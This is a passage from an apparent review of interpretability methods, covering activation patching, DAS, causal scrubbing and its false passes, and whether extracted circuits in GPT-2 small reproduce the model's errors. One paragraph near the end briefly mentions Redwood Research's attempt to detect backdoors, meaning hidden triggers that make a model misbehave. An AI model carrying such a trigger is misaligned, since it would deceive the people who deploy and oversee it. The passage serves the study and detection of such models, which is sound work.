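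The experiments also confirmed that training can lead DAS to use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with the more visible pathways present, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them, so a high success rate was not evidence about the network's ordinary mechanism.

In models without planted units, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions with any method, model and task relied on out-of-range neurons, and the share rounded to zero for full copies. This is reassuring about copying the residual stream at one token between prompts that differ in a single feature, but it is much weaker evidence about random sources or patches to many heads. The check for out-of-range neurons caught 80 to 94% of successes known to use the wrong mechanism when individual neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural.

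Liu and Chen also trained DAS on these unmodified models while preventing it from using the most obvious directions. In Pythia-6.9B, when only the main direction was excluded, none of the 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range neurons. They consider this consistent with a point they credit to Wu and colleagues, that the genuine signal can extend over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes on the verb task relied on out-of-range neurons. These successes may have used wrong mechanisms, but this isn't confirmed because later layers may also have reacted to the clamping.

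### How the distance between prompts matters

A patched activation can be natural and still interact strongly with the run that receives it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction described earlier, between a component and its bypass (the routes around it). If $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's values on the two inputs and $\delta_B$ is the corresponding difference in the bypass, then

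$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert\, \lVert \delta_B \rVert\, C$$

where $C$ is the greatest curvature of the output within the region spanned by the two ordinary runs and the two mixed ones. If the curvature stays the same, halving both differences reduces the limit to a quarter.

In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads twice, first by copying each head's value from a corrupted prompt into the original run, then by copying it from the original prompt into the corrupted run. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed only in a singular or plural word, and at 0.919 on the Mary-and-John task when the corruption swapped the names. The correlation fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names.

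The effect of patching head 9.9, one of the name movers, depends heavily on which run surrounds it. Copying its original value into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but copying its corrupted value into the original run lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction accounts for the gap of 2.281. These figures don't measure how unnatural either mixed run is.

### Can experimenters repair a patched activation?

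One possible repair is to train the intervention to produce more natural activations. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS, called the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, they found natural activations with the feature values that the patched activation should have. The penalty grows as the patched activation $\hat h$ moves away from their average, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

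In a 7-billion-parameter model, small amounts of this penalty reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, while ordinary DAS gave 0.032. Both were more than 99% accurate. The penalty also improved accuracy when Grant and colleagues tested the learned directions on different classes.

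However, it reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and its target can be an average that never occurs naturally. It also works only if the experimenter is training something, such as a direction to copy. When resampling a whole head, the experimenter can adjust only the choice of source.

Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on the more visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate on the pronoun task also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they prevented DAS from using the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted units.

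Another approach is to correct the activation after patching. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) describes a diffusion model trained on one billion residual-stream activations. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in steps. To repair an altered activation, the researchers blend it with an equal share of noise, which the model then removes in 20 steps. The result should lie closer to the natural distribution and keep most of the original meaning.

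The repair was tested on steering, where an experimenter adds a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. It made the text more fluent at the same steering strength. It wasn't tested on circuits, where it could cause a new problem. Suppose two components normally agree, and the experimenter has replaced one of them so that they disagree. In the nearest natural states, they agree again, so the repair may restore the information the experimenter removed, or change the component that was supposed to stay fixed. In either case, the experiment no longer tests the original replacement.

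Replacing ordinary activations with repaired ones also raised the loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by about 0.05, so a circuit test would need an unpatched run with the same repair for comparison. This diffusion model processes one token's activation at a time, in the middle layer. It can make the combined residual stream at that position more natural, but it can't account for whether that position fits with the others because it doesn't receive their activations.

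### Why some tests have to leave the distribution

Requiring the whole patched state to be one that occurs naturally is too strict for most causal tests. Suppose two signals always agree on ordinary inputs, and a later head reads only one of them. To find out which one, the experimenter has to make them disagree, which creates a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant and colleagues note that an experimenter may even want to change directions that should have no effect, to check that they have none.

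An experimenter who uses very similar prompts can miss the heads that detect repeated names in GPT-2 small. When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, replacing head 5.5 causes the second-most damage of any head. When the corruption only swaps the names, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26. The larger difference is useful here because it removes the repetition that these heads detect. Another corrupted prompt could differ just as much from the base prompt and still keep the repetition.

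Leaving the distribution is therefore sometimes necessary, but not every unnatural state is informative. If later layers read only one of the two signals, they respond to the mismatch as they would in an ordinary run. If they combine both nonlinearly, they may respond in a way that training never shaped. The experimenter is often trying to find out which of these is true.

The best compromise is usually to break the correlation being tested and preserve as many others as possible, for instance by using matched sources. How much divergence is acceptable also depends on the claim. An unusual mechanism may not matter if the claim is that changing a component is enough to control the output, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that the network ordinarily uses the component that way. For claims about ordinary use, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that later layers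 could respond to and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

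## What does a pass or a failure say about the hypothesis?

Causal scrubbing swaps activations in ways the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is true, these swaps should leave the network's average behaviour unchanged, so a change in the average counts against it. But a false hypothesis can also leave the average unchanged, so a pass doesn't prove the hypothesis true.

Redwood Research therefore warns against treating the method like software that checks mathematical proofs. Unlike a valid proof, an explanation of a network can always be overturned by a further argument. Redwood guesses that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

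In practice, researchers apply even the first half of the inference loosely. If any change in the average refuted a hypothesis, every hypothesis in the main results for the parenthesis checker and the induction heads would be false. Researchers instead accept hypotheses that preserve most of the performance. Redwood Research calls this inconsistent, because the feature must match exactly for a swap, while the loss only has to match approximately for a pass.

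### What a failure rules out

A formal hypothesis includes the experimenter's account of the mechanism and also implies that everything the account leaves out can vary independently. A failure shows that at least one of these is wrong, so the account of the mechanism may still be correct but incomplete.

In Redwood Research's toy model, one neuron stores two features that interfere with each other. Suppose another component partly corrects for this interference. If the experimenter takes the interference and the correction from different inputs, the correction no longer matches the interference, and the loss rises. The experimenter was right about which features the neuron stores, but the hypothesis fails because it omits the correction.

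To check whether an omission like this caused a failure, the experimenter can copy the two activations from one source and rerun the test. If the loss drops, the network relied on the relationship between them. If it doesn't, the account of the mechanism is more suspect, although some other unfamiliar combination of activations may have caused the failure.

Failures can still be very informative. The tests on synthetic graphs mentioned earlier are good evidence of this because the experimenters knew the right answer. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order gave an error of about zero, as did the order that swapped the first two digits, which doesn't change their sum. The other orders gave larger errors, which grew as the hypothesis got more of the calculation wrong.

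### Errors that cancel across inputs

The same experimenters also produced false passes. In one of their examples, the input is three digits followed by a number that is either −1 or +1, and the correct output is the sum of all four. The network computes this sum but mistakenly adds 2, so it is always wrong by 2. The false hypothesis is that the fourth number doesn't matter. Scrubbing then takes it from a random input:

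| Fourth number | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1/2 | 2 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| +1 becomes −1 | 1/4 | 0 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%, even though the swap changed the output in half of the runs.

This kind of cancellation is possible only if the network has room to improve. If its loss is zero on every input and can't be negative, no swap can lower the loss to offset increases from other swaps. False passes of this kind are therefore more likely when the network performs badly.

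A different measure of loss can reveal the problem, though not always clearly. With squared error, the intact network has an average loss of 4 and the scrubbed network has an average loss of 6. Shuffling the outputs gives an average of about 55.5, so the hypothesis still recovers 96% of the loss, which many experimenters would count as a pass.

The effects of different parts of a network can also offset each other. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that uses a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. Where the rule does apply, the suppression only hurts performance. A hypothesis that omits the suppressing components then inflates the scrubbed network's score, so it can also omit something useful without a net drop in the score. Splitting correlated noise has a similar effect, as in the parenthesis checker.

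### Features that coincide on the dataset

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish features that always coincide on the dataset, as the earlier OR and AND example showed. The same problem arose with another synthetic graph, which took two numbers between 1 and 9 and checked whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis that it checked whether $x_0 > x_1$ passed perfectly, because the two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers. They differ when $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -1$, but the dataset contained no negative numbers. The pass is therefore reliable evidence only about the graph's answers on this dataset, and it doesn't show that the graph compares the numbers directly.

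A more detailed hypothesis can reduce this ambiguity. If a single node stands for "sorts the list", the test can't identify the sorting method. Giving each step its own node often solves this, because different methods produce different intermediate results and so permit different swaps.

### Two components that can each do the job

In the network that checks whether at least one of two numbers exceeds 3, component A reads the first number and component B reads the second. Suppose both numbers exceed 3 in every base input, but the sources come from a wider dataset in which each number exceeds 3 half the time.

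Copying only A's activation from a source never changes the answer, because B still detects a number above 3. Copying only B's activation never changes it either. Each component therefore passes a test that it is unimportant, even though the network needs at least one of them.

The experimenter has to replace both A and B to see this, and the size of the effect depends on their correlation. If the two numbers in a source always fall on the same side of the threshold, copying A and B from one source gives the wrong answer half the time. Drawing them from separate sources breaks the correlation, and the answer is then wrong only a quarter of the time, because both draws have to be low.

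The name mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups are a real example of redundancy. A pass for one of these heads shows that the network can work without it while the others are intact, which is a much weaker result than showing that the head does nothing.

### A false hypothesis that multiplies the reward

Redwood Research's most extreme example is a guessing game. The input is a whole number and a setting, EASY or HARD, which are equally common. The model can either guess the last bit of the number's hash or answer "I don't know". The hash is the output of a function that scrambles the number so thoroughly that the result looks random.

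| Setting | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute the hash, so its guesses are right half the time. Guessing earns 0.5 on average in EASY games and −5 in HARD ones. The best strategy is to guess in EASY games and answer "I don't know" in HARD ones, which gives a mean reward of

$$\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.25$$

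The hypothesis that the model outputs its guess in EASY games and the correct answer in HARD ones is false. It has only an output node, so causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one for which the hypothesis gives the same output, then runs the model on the replacement.

Suppose the input is a HARD game whose correct answer is 1. Half of the possible replacements are other HARD games whose correct answer is 1, where the model answers "I don't know". The other half are EASY games where it guesses 1. That guess is correct for the HARD game and earns 10, even if it was wrong for the EASY game it came from. The average reward in HARD games rises from 0 to 5.

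In EASY games, half of the replacements are other EASY games with the same guess, so the reward is 0.5 on average as before. The rest are HARD games, which give "I don't know" and a reward of 0. The average in EASY games therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the mean reward is

$$\tfrac12(0.25) + \tfrac12(5) = 2.625$$

The scrubbed model gets more than ten times as much reward as the real one, although the hypothesis is wrong about half of the inputs. The extra reward comes from matching each input to a source with the correct answer, which supplies information about the hash that the real model lacks. The swap also breaks the link between HARD games and "I don't know", which normally keeps the model from guessing when it can't work out the answer.

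A careful experimenter would notice this result, because a reward that is far too high also contradicts the hypothesis. But the excess could offset omissions elsewhere, and then the total might look right.

### Comparing outputs one input at a time

Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input before averaging avoids cancellation, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did with losses in path patching. In the example with the fourth number, the output changes by 2 in half of the runs, so the average absolute change is 1 instead of 0. The false hypothesis about the game would fail too, because half of the answers in HARD games change.

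Redwood Research prefers to compare average losses, because comparing individual outputs can require a hypothesis to explain noise. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still gives a particular output for each input. To reproduce those outputs, a hypothesis would have to describe the network in great detail.

This objection is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the loss is low on one dataset, but weaker if the aim is to predict how the network will behave on other data. A component that raises the loss on some inputs and lowers it equally on others looks like noise in the average loss, but it could matter a great deal on new data.

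A reader of Redwood Research's appendix illustrated the problem with a network that has learned $\sin x$. Suppose the experimenter measures squared error on a subset of the data where every label is 0. A scrubbed network that outputs $\cos x$ has the same average error over a full cycle, so the hypothesis passes although the outputs are quite different. The reply was that an experimenter who wants to explain why the network tracks $\sin x$ should measure the distance from $\sin x$ instead.

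The reply also showed that matching every output is not enough. Suppose the network computes

$$\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$$

with a separate component for each term. A circuit with just the first component has exactly the right output on every input, but it omits the other two components. Comparing outputs therefore prevents cancellation between inputs but not between components on the same input.

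No single measure avoids all these problems, so it makes sense to use several. If a circuit does well on one and badly on all the others, the experimenter has probably fitted the circuit to that measure.

### An adversary and the worst swap

Another remedy is to have the adversary mentioned earlier add details to the hypothesis. The experimenter combines the original claims with the added ones and allows a swap only if both sets allow it. If the added details change the predicted loss considerably, the original hypothesis omitted something that matters.

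This works well in the guessing game. The adversary adds the claim that the setting matters, so HARD games can be replaced only by other HARD games. The model then answers "I don't know" in all of them, and the mean reward returns to 0.25.

It doesn't work for the example with the fourth number. No matter how the adversary divides the inputs into groups, the base and the source come from the same group, so a change from −1 to +1 remains exactly as common as the reverse, and the average error stays at 2.

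A stricter test has an adversary choose the worst permitted swap instead of drawing one at random. If every source has +1 as its fourth number, the average error rises to 3 and the false hypothesis fails. In the guessing game, the mean reward is 0 if every source is HARD and 5.25 if every source is EASY. If the hypothesis were true, it would be 0.25 in both cases.

However, the worst result is a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is overall, because one bad swap can determine it. The worst swap is also more likely to put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, so even a correct account of ordinary behaviour may fail. The worst pairs of inputs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found are useful for discovering what a circuit omits, but are a harsh standard for accepting or rejecting it.

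Hypotheses can be hard to join when the adversary wants to rewrite the network in a way that doesn't fit the original graph. For example, one hypothesis might treat two activations as separate nodes, while the other treats their sum and difference as the nodes. Redwood Research didn't know how to join hypotheses in such cases, and said that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had worked on a similar problem for some time, hadn't solved it either.

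An adversary also gives the experimenter no reason to be specific. A hypothesis that permits almost no swaps leaves the adversary almost nothing to restrict, but it explains very little. One proposal was to limit how much a hypothesis can reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs, which would force it to permit more swaps. After enough additions, people might also no longer understand the explanation.

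### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

The same circuit can pass or fail depending on how the experimenter ablates everything outside it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 that made circuit evaluation more systematic. Miller and colleagues showed that scores depend greatly on the ablation method. Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a behaviour, contains the parts responsible for it and has no unnecessary ones.

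Zhang and colleagues also test whether a circuit gives the same wrong answers as the model. In the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would match the model on 99.1% of the prompts without reproducing any of its errors, so an overall average can't show whether a circuit makes the same mistakes.

They tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and three circuits found by automated methods. The automated methods were ACDC, EAP-IG (which uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance) and Edge Pruning (which trains a switch for each edge). The faithfulness score in the table is 1 if the circuit's average margin between the right and wrong names equals the model's, and 0 if it equals an empty circuit's.

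| Circuit | Replacement | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Manual | Resampled | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC | Resampled | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG | Resampled | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
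| Edge Pruning | Resampled | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

The manual circuit looks nearly complete under mean ablation but not under resampling. The Edge Pruning circuit does better under resampling, where its margin is almost exactly right, than under mean ablation, where its margin is about 49% too large. But under either ablation, it reproduces fewer than one in five of the model's errors.

All four circuits reproduce more errors under resampling, but this doesn't necessarily mean that resampling reveals the model's mechanism better. Each circuit has only two names to choose from, so if it chooses the wrong name more often for any reason, it will reproduce more errors by chance.

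A comparison by Zhang and colleagues helps to separate the two effects. They paired prompts that the model got wrong with prompts that it got right by about the same margin. From their figures, we can calculate how often each circuit chose the wrong name in each group:

| Circuit | Replacement | Wrong when the model is right | Wrong when the model is wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
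| Manual | Mean | 5.1% | 14.8% | 9.7 |
| Manual | Resampled | 28.7% | 40.0% | 11.3 |
| ACDC | Mean | 8.9% | 11.3% | 2.4 |
| ACDC | Resampled | 19.1% | 24.1% | 5.0 |
| EAP-IG | Mean | 18.1% | 42.4% | 24.3 |
| EAP-IG | Resampled | 26.6% | 51.8% | 25.2 |
| Edge Pruning | Mean | 7.0% | 11.1% | 4.1 |
| Edge Pruning | Resampled | 15.7% | 17.3% | 1.6 |

The difference in the last column is a rough measure of how well a circuit matches the model's particular mistakes. It barely changes with the replacement method, so most of the extra agreement under resampling probably comes from a general increase in wrong answers. EAP-IG does best under both methods, but its circuit is also much larger, with 6,498 edges to ACDC's 402.

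A small gap between agreement on the model's right and wrong answers can also be misleading. In the task of predicting parameter names in Python documentation, resampling reduced the manual circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on the model's right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits miss them. On a set of difficult science questions, Google's Gemma-2 model was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit. Yet the circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

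In a follow-up with ACDC on the Mary-and-John task, increasing the weight on errors to half of the total during the search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Choosing replacement values from error prompts also helped, but no more than simply shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name.

The most successful remedy was to add missing parts. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads whose outputs would restore the model's errors in the manual circuit, and added 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, these additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% under mean ablation. Random additions of similar structure reached 41.3% at most. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points, but in a further check on 5,200 prompts it fell by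 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit they had set.

The additions also improved agreement under a different protocol, resampling, where agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers.

They then traced where some of the errors came from. In a prompt containing "gave a bone to", the object "bone" has no bearing on which name is correct. The circuit with the added heads had newly reproduced errors on 137 prompts. When they replaced the information those heads read from the object with information from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of them. The object had been influencing the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the manual circuit.

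Some of the errors that an average would hide had a consistent, traceable cause, which weakens the objection that matching individual outputs means explaining noise. Reproducing errors doesn't prove that a circuit has the right mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only as a necessary test.

### What do the scores mean?

Buck Shlegeris, who led the work on causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, came to doubt that he could interpret its scores. In a comment on Redwood's post a few months after publication, he called this his biggest regret about the research. He gave 20% and 50% as typical scores for the induction and parenthesis hypotheses, which is lower than most of the published ones, and said he didn't know whether they meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%.

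To solve this, he proposed judging explanations by how useful they are. Researchers could search for explanations with high causal scrubbing scores, then check whether those explanations help them construct inputs that fool the model or tell which of two mechanisms it is using. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text but evaluate them largely on other abilities.

In a later review, Shlegeris still thought the measure was the most reasonable one available, but he saw the main contribution as a negative result about interpretability. He thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model, and that few researchers had adopted the method partly because it made their explanations look bad.

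In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that the scores for several published explanations were "pretty unimpressive" and contributed to Redwood's decision to move away from interpretability. Greenblatt had also studied how small language models choose between "is" and "was", and found many minor heuristics with no simple summary. He argues that researchers often show by intervention that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, then call it the explanation without asking how much of the behaviour it accounts for.

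They also report that when they tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), methods inspired partly by causal scrubbing did worse than simple ones. This is only one application, and they don't give figures, but it is the kind of practical test that Shlegeris had recommended.

Another researcher, replying to Shlegeris's review on Redwood Research's post, was more favourable and reported that the method had worked reasonably well on many small models. He had written his own version to test explanations of how small networks perform modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and those explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of public interpretability challenges. He thought so few people used the method partly because it tended to give other explanations low scores.

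Shlegeris has also suggested describing causal scrubbing more modestly, as a way to derive an especially strong prediction from a hypothesis and compare it with the network's behavior. Making all the permitted swaps at once is a much more demanding test than making any one of them, so an explanation can fail it and still correctly predict what happens when an experimenter changes a single component.
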